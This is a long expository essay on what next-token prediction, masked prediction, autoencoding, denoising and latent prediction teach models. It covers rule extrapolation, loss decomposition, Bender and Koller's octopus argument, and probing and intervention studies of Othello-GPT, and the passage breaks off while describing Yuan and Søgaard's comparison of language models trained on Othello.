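# What Next-Token Prediction and Reconstruction Teach Models Beyond Their Training Data

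## The training objectives and the question they raise

A language model is a neural network that takes text and outputs a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Developers train it by next-token prediction, which means feeding it text that people have written and adjusting its parameters so that it gives more probability to the token that followed. Many image and video models learn by reconstruction. Developers hide or damage part of a picture and adjust the network until its output is close to the original. Neither method needs labeled data, so both work on very large collections.

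Both methods score a model only on how well it predicts tokens or pixels, not on whether it represents the game that a chess column reports or the solid objects that a photograph shows. Researchers disagree about whether a network trained this way learns something about the process that produced the data, or only the regularities that lower its error on more data of the same kind. Networks that have learned one or the other can behave identically until conditions change.

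### What the network has to predict

**Next-token prediction** rests on the chain rule of probability, which splits the probability of a whole sequence into a product of one-step predictions. A network with every one-step prediction right would therefore have the joint distribution of the sequence right, which is how *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) presents the objective. The loss, called cross-entropy, is

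$$L=-\sum_{t}\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_0,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

where $p_\theta$ is the probability that the network gives to the actual token $x_t$. Suppose a text runs "she put the kettle on the stove". If the network gave "stove" a probability of 0.5, that token adds 0.69 to the loss; at 0.05 it adds 3.0. A sensible alternative such as "hob" earns nothing on this occasion. Over many similar texts, though, the lowest average loss goes to probabilities that match how often each word follows.

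**Masked-token prediction** uses the words on both sides. In *BERT* (2018), researchers at Google picked 15% of the tokens at random and trained the network to recover them:

$$L=-\sum_{t\in M}\log p_\theta(x_t\mid \tilde{x})$$

Here $M$ is the set of picked positions and $\tilde{x}$ is the altered sentence. Their example is "my dog is hairy", with "hairy" picked. A blank marker replaces the picked word 80% of the time, a random word replaces it 10% of the time ("my dog is apple"), and the word stays the same the remaining 10%. According to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), this mix is meant to keep the network from depending on the blank marker, which never appears when developers later adapt the network to a task.

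**An autoencoder** has an encoder $f$, which turns the input into an internal code, and a decoder $g$, which turns the code back into an input. Training minimizes

$$L=\lVert x-g(f(x))\rVert^2$$

Suppose an autoencoder is trained on pairs of numbers in which the second is always twice the first, and its code has room for only one number. The encoder can keep the 3 of (3, 6), and the decoder can restore the 6 by doubling the 3. Given (3, 5), the same network returns (3, 6), a squared error of 1, so the error separates pairs that follow the rule from pairs that break it. If the code had room for two numbers, the network could copy every pair without error, whether or not the pair followed the rule. In LeCun and Manyika's published conversation *Learning Abstractions* (2026), Yann LeCun says that an autoencoder with zero error on every input has captured no interesting dependencies in its input.

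**A masked autoencoder** blocks the copying by hiding part of the input. In *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (2021), the researchers cut each image into patches, removed a random selection, passed only the visible patches to the encoder and had a small decoder fill the gaps. The loss is the mean squared difference in pixel values over the set $M$ of hidden patches:

$$L=\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i\in M}\lVert x_i-\hat{x}_i\rVert^2$$

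Given everything visible, a hidden one-pixel patch might be equally likely to be black (0) or white (1). Predicting 0.5 always gives a squared error of 0.25, while predicting either colour gives an average squared error of 0.5. Training on squared error therefore favours a grey that never occurs in the data. A token predictor with two equally likely next tokens can instead assign each a probability of 0.5.

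**Denoising** is the training task behind diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. In *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020), the network receives a mixture of a clean image $x_0$ and random noise $\epsilon$, and has to output the noise:

$$L=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,\;t)\rVert^2$$

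The number $\bar\alpha_t$ sets how much of the image remains at noise level $t$. With $\bar\alpha_t=0.64$, a pixel of value 0.5 and a noise draw of −1 give 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.2. The network receives −0.2 and should output −1. This pixel alone doesn't determine the noise, so the network has to rely on the surrounding pixels and on what images in the training set are like. Once the noise is known, the clean pixel follows from (−0.2 + 0.6) / 0.8 = 0.5, so *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) treats predicting the noise and predicting the clean image as equivalent. The best possible prediction is again an average, here over all clean images that could have produced the noisy one.

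**Latent prediction** changes the target. A second network, the predictor, has to match a learned representation of the missing part, and the pixels themselves drop out of the loss:

$$L=\lVert \mathrm{Pred}(\mathrm{Enc}(x_{\text{visible}}))-\mathrm{Enc}(x_{\text{hidden}})\rVert^2$$

In a film of a car passing a tree on a windy day, every misplaced leaf adds to a pixel predictor's loss. The encoder of a latent predictor may learn to keep the car's position and discard the leaves. However, an encoder that outputs the same constant for every input makes the latent predictor's loss zero, a failure researchers call collapse. LeCun's (2026) lecture slides, *World Models*, list ways to prevent it, including extra terms that push the representation to carry as much information as possible. LeCun calls the latent-predictor design JEPA (joint-embedding predictive architecture) and contrasts it with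 language models, masked autoencoders and diffusion models, all of which he classes as generative because they have to predict the input in full detail.

### A game given only as a list of moves

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8×8 board, and each new disc flips the opposing discs that it traps in a line. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) wrote each game as a list of squares (E3, D3, C5 and so on) and trained a small language model to predict the next square. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square that is empty at the start. The training data did not include the board, the rules or the disc colours, and nothing in it indicated that C4 is next to B4.

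The *training distribution* is the probability distribution from which the training examples come. Li, Hopkins and colleagues used two. For one, they generated 20 million random legal games for training. For the other, they used about 140,000 championship games, in which people were presumably trying to win. The rules are the same in both, but legal moves that serve no purpose are common in the random games and rare in the championship games.

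The *state* is whatever determines what can follow. In Othello, this is the board position and whose turn it is. The list of moves determines the state, but finding the state from the list requires working through all the flips. Different lists can lead to the same position.

A *world model* is an internal representation of the state and how it changes, which the network uses to make predictions. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* traces the idea, which predates AI, to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who in 1943 imagined an organism trying out alternatives on a "small-scale model" of reality in its head. Usage varies a good deal. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, require only a representation of the current state, while LeCun also requires a prediction of how an action would change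 it.

Researchers look for such a representation with a *probe*, a small separate model that they train to read a chosen property from the network's internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to its output). For Othello, they run the network on many unfinished games, record the activations, train a probe to output "black", "white" or "empty" for a given square, and test the probe on new games. In an *intervention*, they alter the activations until the probe's output for a square such as E6 changes from "white" to "black", let the network finish its calculation, and check whether its predictions now fit the altered board.

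### Three claims behind the word "understanding"

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg write that asking whether a network "understands" its input is "a recipe for (ironically) misunderstandings". The word can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

**The state is encoded in the activations.** Probing bears on this claim, and Li, Viégas and Wattenberg give it a formal version. Let $w$ be a situation in the world, $\alpha$ the process that turns it into input data, $f_1$ the part of the network that produces the activations, and $g$ the probe. The activations contain a model of the world if

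$$g(f_1(\alpha(w)))=\varphi(w)$$

where $\varphi$ maps the situation to a simplified description, such as the Othello board. (In practice a good approximation has to do.) Both $g$ and $\varphi$ must come from a class of simple functions chosen in advance, because otherwise the condition is nearly empty. The blog post *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* explains why with the Othello model: the activations might be no more than a compressed copy of the move list, and a powerful enough probe could work out the board from that by itself. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg add that the same kind of simple function must fail on the raw input. Plain counts of which words occur together already contain a rough linear map of some geography, so finding geography inside a language model does not yet show that the network computed anything.

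**The model uses the state.** A network could hold the board in one part of its activations and calculate its move from another part. Even a perfectly accurate probe can't rule this out, but an intervention can, and so can circuit analysis, in which researchers trace the steps from input to output. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg give the example of a network that other researchers had trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. Fixing that neuron at zero made the network write negative continuations, and fixing it at one made it write positive ones. The neuron therefore affects the tone, but it does not determine the next character by itself. Most causal findings are likely to be partial in this way.

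**It carries over to new tasks or conditions.** This claim about behaviour requires tests under conditions absent from the training distribution, or experiments that vary the objective while holding the data fixed. High accuracy on familiar data cannot support it. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg point out that a lookup table could predict every position in tic-tac-toe perfectly without containing anything one would call a model of the game. A model can also use a representation that does not carry over. A network might track the Othello board through many separate rules tied to particular squares, as some researchers believe the trained model does, and such rules would be of little help on a 10×10 board. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg suspect that the most one can hope to find in general-purpose systems is "local" world models, active in some contexts and absent in others. If they are right, we should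 not expect a single yes-or-no answer for a large language model.

### What the main disputants hold

Ilya Sutskever gave the best-known statement of the optimistic view when he was chief scientist of OpenAI. "Predicting the next token well means that you understand the underlying reality," he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He reasoned that the statistics of text result from how people think, feel and act, so a network that compresses those statistics has to capture what generates them. He concluded that such a network could work out what a person wiser than anyone in its data would do. The argument does not establish how low the loss has to go for a model to predict "well", or whether any actual model has reached that point. In a later interview with Patel, *Ilya Sutskever*, he was less optimistic about existing systems and said that they generalize "dramatically worse than people".

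Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argue in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that "a system trained only on form has a priori no way to learn meaning." They define form as the observable side of language, such as marks or bytes, and meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to convey with it. A probe that finds a board position inside a network therefore does not directly refute them, because it does not show that the network connects its tokens to anyone's intentions. But they also predict that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test, and experiments can address that claim about behaviour.

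LeCun objects to training models to predict their input. "Don't make predictions in input space, make predictions in representation space," he says in his conversation with Manyika. He concedes that predicting the input works for text, and better than he expected, because the number of possible words is finite and a network can output a probability for each. Nobody knows how to do the same for all possible video frames, and most of the detail in a future frame is unpredictable anyway. He also wants more from a world model than the Othello setting requires. In a lecture reported by Brown University (2026), he defined a world model as a system that predicts the next state of the world from the current one and an imagined action. He has a stake in the outcome as executive chairman of AMI Labs, a startup that builds such systems on the JEPA design.

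### Why the scores of 2026 systems do not settle it

LeCun acknowledges in his slides that AI can write code, pass the bar exam and win the International Mathematical Olympiad. These achievements do not settle the question, because next-token prediction is only the first stage of training such systems, called pretraining. As LeCun and Manyika describe, developers then retrain the model on answers from experts. They also have people rate its outputs and adjust its parameters to favor the better ones, which is a form of reinforcement learning. Where a computer can check a program or a proof, the check can replace the human rating. Some systems also produce many candidate answers and use a second network to choose among them.

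Sutskever told Patel that companies now use more compute for reinforcement learning, one of these later stages, than for pretraining, though he was going by what people say on Twitter. He also suspects that developers take inspiration from the evaluations when they design reinforcement-learning tasks. If so, a high score partly reflects practice on tasks similar to the test. Failures are just as hard to attribute. A model may fix a bug, introduce another, and then bring back the first. One of his two explanations is that reinforcement learning has made the model too narrowly focused, in which case the failure is not evidence against next-token prediction.

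Evidence about an objective therefore has to come from base models, which are language models after pretraining but before any later stages, or from models that researchers trained on that objective alone. A base model is large enough to make the question interesting, but its training data are so vast that, as Sutskever says, it is very hard to understand how the model relies on them. With a model like the Othello one, researchers know every game in the training set and start from random parameters, so whatever they find inside the model must come from the objective, the data and the architecture. But a board game has a small state and exact rules, unlike the world that people write about.

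## What a low prediction loss implies in theory

Sutskever's claim that good prediction requires understanding depends on how much we can infer about a model from a low loss. Part of the answer is mathematical and holds for next-token predictors of any size.

### The two parts of the loss

Let $p$ be the training distribution and $q$ the distribution that the model gives to the same sequences. The expected loss is then a sum of two terms:

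$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[-\log q(x)]=\underbrace{-\sum_x p(x)\log p(x)}_{H(p)}+\underbrace{\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}}_{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}$$

$H(p)$ is the entropy of the data, or how unpredictable they are even to someone who knows every true probability. The other term, the KL divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree. Suppose that 70% of sentences beginning "she put the kettle on the" continue with "stove" and 30% with "hob". The entropy of that word is 0.61. A model that gives each word a probability of 0.5 has an expected loss of 0.69, so its divergence is 0.08, which is the most that training can remove. Developers can measure only the sum of the two terms, and since nobody knows the exact entropy of written English, they can't work out how much of a language model's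 loss is divergence.

The chain rule splits the divergence into steps:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_t\sum_{x_{<t}}p(x_{<t})\;\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\big)$$

Here $x_{<t}$ is the text so far. The loss weights each error in predicting the next token by how often that text occurs, so errors after text that never occurs don't affect it. The lowest possible loss therefore determines the model's predictions after every beginning that can occur in the data, but doesn't constrain them after any other.

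### Prompts that break the pattern

A language model will continue even a prompt that has zero probability under its training distribution. Consider the artificial language $a^nb^n$, whose strings (ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on) have equal numbers of a's and b's, with every a before every b. The prompt bbaab breaks the ordering rule, and no continuation can fix that. A model could still satisfy the counting rule by adding one a and then stopping, or it could stop at once, or add ten b's. Its expected loss is the same in each case, because the prompt never occurs in the training distribution. In *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models*, Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) call it *rule extrapolation* when a model keeps to one rule after the prompt has broken the other.

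Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, trained a small transformer, the architecture behind most language models, on this language. They then gave it eight-letter prompts that no continuation could make grammatical. On average over 20 training runs, it restored the equal count in 43.7% of cases. They also trained two versions with an extra loss term on broken prompts. The version trained on completions with unequal counts followed the counting rule 0% of the time, and the one trained on equal counts followed it 83% of the time. All three models had almost the same loss on ordinary strings (0.0215, 0.0223 and 0.0199).

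The two extra versions saw data that the ordinary one did not, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary training could have ended anywhere between 0% and 83%. The 20 ordinary runs ranged from 34% to 63%. But no one could have identified the version from its loss on ordinary strings alone. Reizinger and colleagues attribute the 43.7% to *inductive bias*, a learner's tendency to settle on certain kinds of function when several fit the data.

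This bias differs between architectures. Mészáros and colleagues compared the transformer with the older LSTM and the newer Mamba, which both read one token at a time and carry a fixed-size memory. Besides $a^nb^n$, they used a language of b's followed by an even number of a's, with prompts that began with an a.

| | Loss on $a^nb^n$ | Kept the equal count on broken prompts | Loss on $b^na^{2m}$ | Kept the even number on broken prompts |
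|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.022 | 66% | 0.039 | 7% |
| LSTM | 0.019 | 38% | 0.037 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.019 | 30% | 0.038 | 96% |
| Random letters | – | 15% | – | 50% |

These percentages are averages over five runs, and they somewhat overstate the models' accuracy because Mészáros and colleagues chose the highest accuracies they measured, but the comparison is still informative. On $a^nb^n$, the transformer had the worst loss of the three models but extrapolated best. On the other language, its loss was within 0.002 of the LSTM's, but it followed the even-number rule only 16% of the time, even when the prompt was intact. Mészáros and colleagues suspect that transformers have trouble telling odd counts from even ones.

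They also ask what a rational learner should do with a broken prompt. Their answer adapts Solomonoff induction, an idealized method that considers every computable explanation of the data and favours those with short programs:

$$p_R(x_n\mid x_{<n},D)=\sum_i\alpha(p_i\mid D)\,p_i(x_n\mid x_{<n}),\qquad \alpha(p_i)=2^{-K(p_i)}$$

Each $p_i$ is a candidate rule that makes a prediction after any prompt, including an impossible one. $K(p_i)$ is the length of its shortest program in bits, and $D$ is the training data. A candidate that needs ten more bits than its rival starts with about a thousandth of the rival's weight. As long as both fit the training data equally well, adding more doesn't change that ratio, so the preference for short programs determines the predictions on broken prompts. Mészáros and colleagues found that their transformer learned the ordering rule, which is simpler, before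 the equal count, which is some evidence that real networks have a similar preference. But no computer can carry out the full method, and they only conjecture that models closer to it would extrapolate rules better. The shortest program also may not go on counting after bbaab, since one that stops there might be just as short.

If every sequence has some probability above zero, only one distribution achieves the perfect score. Natural language may come close to meeting this condition, since people write all sorts of things. But real models are never perfect, and Reizinger and colleagues prove that a model can behave very differently from the true distribution even when the divergence between them is tiny. Their example is in-context learning, in which a model infers a task from examples in its prompt, such as a list of people with their nationalities. They start from an artificial distribution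 that provably has this ability and swap the two most likely answers, but only after prompts of exactly this form. Such prompts become exponentially rarer as the number of examples grows. So for any divergence above zero, however small, some model within that distance of the original distribution answers long prompts of this kind wrongly.

Suppose one prompt in a million is of a particular kind, and its right answer has a probability of 0.9. A model instead gives that answer a probability of 0.1 and the only alternative 0.9. This error adds less than 0.000002 to the expected loss. Ordinary training may well never produce such a model, but if it doesn't, the reason has to lie in the inductive bias, because correcting the error would barely reduce the loss.

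### An agent on a line

Even on sequences in the data, a model can predict the next token correctly without knowing the exact state. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) uses an agent on a line of positions, here numbered 1 to 5. The agent starts at 1, and at each step it moves left, stays or moves right, choosing at random among the moves that keep it on the line. The model sees only the moves. After "right, right, stay, left" the agent is at 2, and after "right, right, stay, right" it is at 4.

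At position 1 the agent cannot go left, and at 5 it cannot go right. At 2, 3 and 4 all three moves are legal, each with a probability of one third. The next move therefore separates only three groups of positions: 1 alone, 2 to 4 together, and 5 alone. Looking two moves ahead separates all five:

| Position | Legal next moves | Pairs of moves that would leave the line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | stay, right | left then anything; stay then left |
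| 2 | left, stay, right | left then left |
| 3 | left, stay, right | none |
| 4 | left, stay, right | right then right |
| 5 | left, stay | right then anything; stay then right |

Vafa and colleagues call the coarser grouping the **next-token coarsening** of the state. Formally, if $\phi(x)$ is the state after the sequence $x$, then two sequences belong to the same group exactly when

$$\mathrm{NextTokens}(\phi(x))=\mathrm{NextTokens}(\phi(x'))$$

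Othello has such groups too, because two different boards can allow the same set of moves. A network that encoded only a board's group could still list every legal move. Vafa and colleagues measure whether trained networks tend to group boards this way.

The training loss covers every step of a sequence, however, so merging two positions can cause errors at a later step. Suppose a model has merged positions 2 and 3, and the agent moves left. From 2 it lands on 1, where another step left is illegal, and from 3 it lands on 2, where it is legal. An LSTM reads one move at a time without access to earlier ones, so its memory must distinguish the two positions or its next prediction will be wrong in one of the cases. A transformer has access to the whole list of moves at every step, so it could recompute each time whether the agent is at an end of the line and pass on nothing more specific. It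 would presumably have to count steps in some form to do this, but the loss doesn't determine where in the network the count is stored or whether the network could use it for anything else.

The incentive to track the position is also fairly weak. Over a long sequence, the agent spends 4/13 of its time at the two ends, which makes the lowest possible loss 0.97 per move. A model that ignores the position and gives every move a probability of one third has a loss of 1.10, so learning everything about the line lowers the loss by only 0.13 per move.

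Some facts don't affect the loss. If the agent wore a red coat on some days and a blue one on others, and the colour never affected its moves, a model could predict the entire future correctly without representing the colour. When a process is partly random and its state is hidden, prediction requires at most the *belief state*, the probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to the hidden states after seeing the sequence so far. Researchers have looked for belief states inside trained networks.

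### Why prediction helps with later tasks

Theory partly explains why language models are useful for tasks they weren't trained on. *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (2020) starts from the observation that many classification tasks can be rewritten as sentence completions. To find out whether a film review is favourable, one can add "Overall, the film was" and compare the model's probabilities for "great" and "terrible". People write reviews that continue this way, so a model that predicts reviews well has already learned most of the classification.

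The prediction loss equals the entropy of the text plus the model's average divergence from the true next-token distribution. By Pinsker's inequality, a divergence of $\varepsilon$ at some prompt means that the model's probability for any next token is off by at most $\sqrt{\varepsilon/2}$. Suppose that after a scathing review the true probabilities are 0.6 for "terrible" and 0.2 for "great". With a divergence of 0.02, each estimate is off by at most 0.1, so the model still ranks "terrible" above "great". But this requires the divergence to be 0.02 at that prompt, and an average of 0.02 over all text is compatible with a divergence of 20 at one prompt in a thousand. A low loss therefore supports confidence in tasks whose prompts resemble common text, but much less confidence in tasks that people rarely write about or that depend on distinctions that seldom affect the next word.

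### Learners with limited computation

The discussion so far has ignored the learner's computing power. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) argues that the standard measures of information are unhelpful here because they assume an observer capable of unlimited computation. For example, a pseudorandom number generator might stretch a secret 128-bit starting value into a million bits that look like coin flips. Those million bits contain at most 128 bits of entropy, and an observer with unlimited time could test every starting value against the first bits and then predict the rest. But any practical learner does no better than guessing. Almost all of its loss is divergence, which training could remove in principle but not with any feasible amount of computation.

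*Epiplexity* is a proposed measure of the structure in data that an observer with limited computation can learn. It excludes whatever looks random to that observer, including the output of pseudorandom generators and chaotic systems. On this view, three familiar statements about information are doubtful for real learners.

The paper disputes the claim that a deterministic transformation cannot add information. In Othello, the board follows from the list of moves, so writing it out adds nothing for an observer with unlimited computation, but it would save a real network a lot of work. The paper also disputes that the order of data makes no difference. If a text gives two large prime numbers and then their product, a learner that can multiply can predict the product. If the product comes first, the learner has to factor it to predict the primes, which can be infeasible. A third disputed claim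 is that training on likelihood merely matches a distribution. A forecaster who cannot solve the equations of the atmosphere in full may learn about fronts and storms, although neither appears in the equations. The forecaster has then learned something real about the weather without learning the process that generates it.

According to the paper, estimates of epiplexity differ between data sources, track performance on later tasks, and help identify changes to a dataset that improve generalization beyond the training distribution. If these findings hold up, how much a model learns depends on both how structure is presented in the data and how low the loss goes.

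### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller raise a broader objection that applies however well the learner predicts. They define meaning as a set $M$ of pairs $(e,i)$ of expressions and intents, and understanding an expression as recovering $i$ from $e$, but text contains only the $e$'s.

"Climbing towards NLU" illustrates the problem with two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and able to exchange messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. Small talk goes well. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions. The octopus doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refer to, so it copies B's replies to similar messages and says, "Cool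 idea, great job!" A may accept this, but only because she supplies the meaning herself. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks. She asks how to make a weapon, and the octopus has no useful reply.

Two other thought experiments involve no social interaction. In one, a model trained on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, without any inputs or outputs, has to run a program. In the other, a model trained on English text and, separately, on unlabelled photographs has to count the jumping dogs in a picture. Bender and Koller agree that these tests are absurdly unfair, but they regard the unfairness as the point, because anyone who knows what Java or English means can pass them.

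As an argument about behaviour, the octopus story has the same form as the $a^nb^n$ example. The octopus predicts well on the messages it has overheard, but the message about the bear falls outside them, so its record doesn't guarantee a good answer. To conclude that the answer *will* be bad, we must also assume that the octopus can only match new messages to similar old ones. Bender and Koller do assume this, arguing that because people constantly have new things to say, the octopus "would need to memorize infinitely many stimulus-response pairs". But a learner with a compact rule doesn't need to memorize pairs, and whether prediction leads to compact rules is what's in dispute. A language model has also read many accounts of bears, sticks and rope, while the octopus has overheard only two people's chatter. Bender and Koller reply that the amount of text is irrelevant. That reply is fair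 for the claim that text never contains the relation $M$ itself, but much less convincing for the prediction about behaviour.

### What assertions in code can reveal

Bender and Koller concede a gap in the Java example: code on GitHub includes unit tests, which pair programs with results by stating what a piece of code should return. They respond that the learner's developers would have to equip it to recognize and interpret such tests, but this seems unnecessary. After `x = 3; assert x ==`, the most likely next token is `3`, so a model that works out the value of `x` lowers its loss without anyone telling it what a test is.

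In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) ask how much a learner could work out about meaning from such equality checks. They give the learner something more informative than code, an oracle that answers any question of the form "do these two expressions have the same value in this context?" After finitely many questions, the learner must commit to a representation of each expression. A separate comparison step must then use only the representations to judge, in every context and without error, whether two expressions are equal.

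This is possible if every expression has the same value wherever it can occur, as in plain arithmetic, where 2+6 is always 8. To represent an expression, the learner goes through strings in a fixed order, asks the oracle whether each one equals the expression, and uses the first that does. Two expressions then get the same representation exactly when they have the same value.

Learning whether two expressions have the same value can become impossible when values depend on context. Merrill and colleagues construct a family of small languages based on Python, in which a function `leq()` checks whether a number $n$ is less than $M$. The value of $n$ differs from program to program, while $M$ is fixed for the whole language, unknown to the learner, and possibly infinite. Suppose the learner asks whether `leq()` equals `True` at $n=5$, $n=80$ and $n=1000$, and the answer is "equal" each time.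 Those answers fit both an infinite $M$ and $M=1001$, so the learner has to represent the expressions the same way in both cases. But at $n=1001$, `leq()` equals `True` only in the first case. Asking more questions doesn't solve the problem, because some larger finite $M$ would still fit all the answers.

The proof is sound, but it depends on strong assumptions: the learner must never make an error, the contexts have no upper limit, and the learner has no prior idea of $M$. Merrill and colleagues note that if $n$ has a known maximum, a search that keeps halving the range finds $M$ quickly. For a maximum of one million, about 20 questions are enough. They also say that they prove nothing about natural languages, though they expect those to be harder. The difficulty seems to come more from having finite evidence than from anything missing in written language. Someone who could run the programs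 would also see only finitely many results, and would be no better able to rule out a larger $M$ unless somebody revealed it.

By contrast, the later paper *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen, 2022) proves that one can recover from a perfect language model which sentences entail which others, provided that the speakers behind the text follow basic principles of communication, such as being informative. Such speakers rarely say "I have a cat" and then add "I have a pet", because the addition tells the listener nothing new, so the rarity of a continuation can be evidence of entailment. The proof requires idealized speakers and a model that matches the true distribution of text exactly, although Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen could also extract entailments from the predictions of a model they trained on text from such speakers. The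 result concerns what sentences mean in general, not what a particular speaker intends, a distinction that *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) treats as central to this debate. Bender and Koller, however, deny that form alone suffices for either.

### Disputes about what meaning is

Other replies reject the definition of meaning. Piantadosi and Hill argue in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022) that a concept's meaning comes largely from its role among other concepts. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes their case with the words "justice", "prime number" and "quark", none of which people learn by pointing at things. If Piantadosi and Hill are right, the training objective cannot settle the question in advance, and researchers have to examine how a model's internal states relate to one another. The same overview attributes to Ellie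 Pavlick the related view that the question is entirely empirical.

*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023), by Mandelkern and Linzen, argues that a model may inherit reference from the community whose writing it is trained on. People can refer to the mathematician Peano without having met him because they belong to a community in which the name has a history of use, and the same may hold for the model. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) defends the sceptical view. In a 2022 survey of language-processing researchers, cited in *Agentic Large Language Models*, about half agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, Potts, Icard and colleagues (2021) found no definitive reason to think that such models could never understand language, and none to think that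 they obviously could.

Even if a model's words refer to things because the words in its training text do, this would show little about what the model has learned. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) argues that even n-gram models, which only count how often short runs of words occur, produce meaningful text. If so, an n-gram model trained on Othello transcripts could output "E3" and refer to a real square without keeping track of the discs.

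## Probing models trained on games and artificial processes

The discs on the board determine which Othello moves are legal, but a network's predictions alone don't show whether it tracks the discs. Li and colleagues therefore looked inside Othello-GPT, a small transformer they had trained on Othello transcripts. It has eight layers and represents each move in the transcript as a vector of 512 numbers, which every layer updates. These vectors are the activations that the probes take as input.

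### Finding the Othello board

After training on 20 million random games, Othello-GPT's most likely next move was illegal in 0.01% of cases on new games, compared with 93.29% before training. Othello has far too many possible games for the network to have memorized them. As a further check, Li and colleagues trained a copy on 20 million games, leaving out the quarter of all possible games that open with C5, one of the four possible first moves. On unseen test games, the copy's top prediction was illegal 0.02% of the time. Different openings can lead to the same position, so the check rules out memorized sequences of moves but not memorized positions.

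Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Even a network with random parameters passes on some information about the moves it receives, so they probed both the trained network and an untrained one. Their linear probes, which can only take weighted sums of the activations, got at least 20.4% of the squares wrong on the trained network and 26.7% on the untrained one. Probes with an extra layer, which can combine activations in more complex ways, had an error of 1.7% on the trained network and 26.2% on the untrained one. If the extra layer had been working out the board by itself, it should have reduced the error on both networks. Training might still have put the list of moves into a form from which such a probe can calculate the board more easily, so the result is strong but not conclusive evidence that the trained network represents the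 board.

The interventions are harder to explain away. For each of 1,000 unfinished games, Li and colleagues picked one square and adjusted the activations until the probe's output for that square changed to a different disc. If the altered board allowed nine moves, for example, they took the network's nine most likely squares and counted both the illegal squares in that list and the legal ones missing from it. The average fell from 2.68 errors per game without the intervention to 0.12 with it. The first number is small because changing one disc affects only a few moves. Each wrong square counts as two errors, since it adds an illegal move and leaves out a legal one, so the network got about one square wrong in every 17 games.

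Another 1,000 cases used altered boards that no sequence of legal moves can produce. Errors in these cases fell from 2.59 to 0.06. No training game contained these boards, so the network can't have memorized which moves go with them. But the interventions changed only one square at a time, so they don't show that the network could handle a board that was unfamiliar throughout.

The interventions also had to cover several layers. In one example, Li and colleagues changed a disc at one layer, and the next layer restored it, presumably by recalculating it from the unaltered list of moves. Editing five successive layers worked best.

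### "Mine" and "yours"

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that Othello-GPT stores the board in a simple form. The poor results of earlier linear probes had suggested a complicated one, but those probes were trained to label discs as black or white, while the network encodes whether a disc belongs to the player about to move. A black disc on C4 is therefore "mine" when it is Black's turn and "yours" when it is White's. To report "black", a probe has to treat "mine" as evidence for black on one turn and against it on the next, and no weighted sum of whose disc it is and whose turn it is can do that.

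Linear probes classified 99.6% of squares correctly when the labels were "mine", "yours" and "empty", but only 75% when the labels distinguished black from white. The lower figure is roughly the accuracy of recognizing the empty squares, which make up nearly half of all squares averaged over a game, and guessing the colour of the rest. A probe's failure therefore doesn't show that a network doesn't represent a property. Although the researchers knew the game's rules completely, they had started with labels that were natural for people but didn't fit the network's representation of the board.

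The simple code also makes it easy to intervene. Nanda and colleagues turned an opponent's disc into one of the player's own by adding a fixed vector to the activations at each layer. This left 0.10 errors per game, about the same as the more elaborate method of Li and colleagues. Erasing a disc by adding the vector for "empty" left 0.02 errors per game, compared with 2.73 without the intervention.

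From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found that the correct list of legal moves appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board, and this became more common towards the end. This fits less well with the idea that the network first works out the board and then reads off the legal moves. The pattern remained when they required only 90% of the board to be correct, or only the squares that make each move legal. The network still used its board representation in these late positions, since altering it changed the predictions as expected, with 0.112 errors compared with 1.988. They suspect that the network uses several methods side by side, including shortcuts that work when few squares are empty. Later circuit studies have looked for such rules of thumb.

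### Other language models and smaller datasets

Othello-GPT is a single small network, but in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, ranging from the small GPT-2 to seven-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. After training on the full set of random games, every model's top prediction was illegal less than 0.1% of the time. With 20,000 random games and no pretraining on text, the error rates were between 24% and 38%. Pretraining on text often made the results worse. On the full championship set, for example, GPT-2's error rate was 13.6% with pretraining and 5.6% without.

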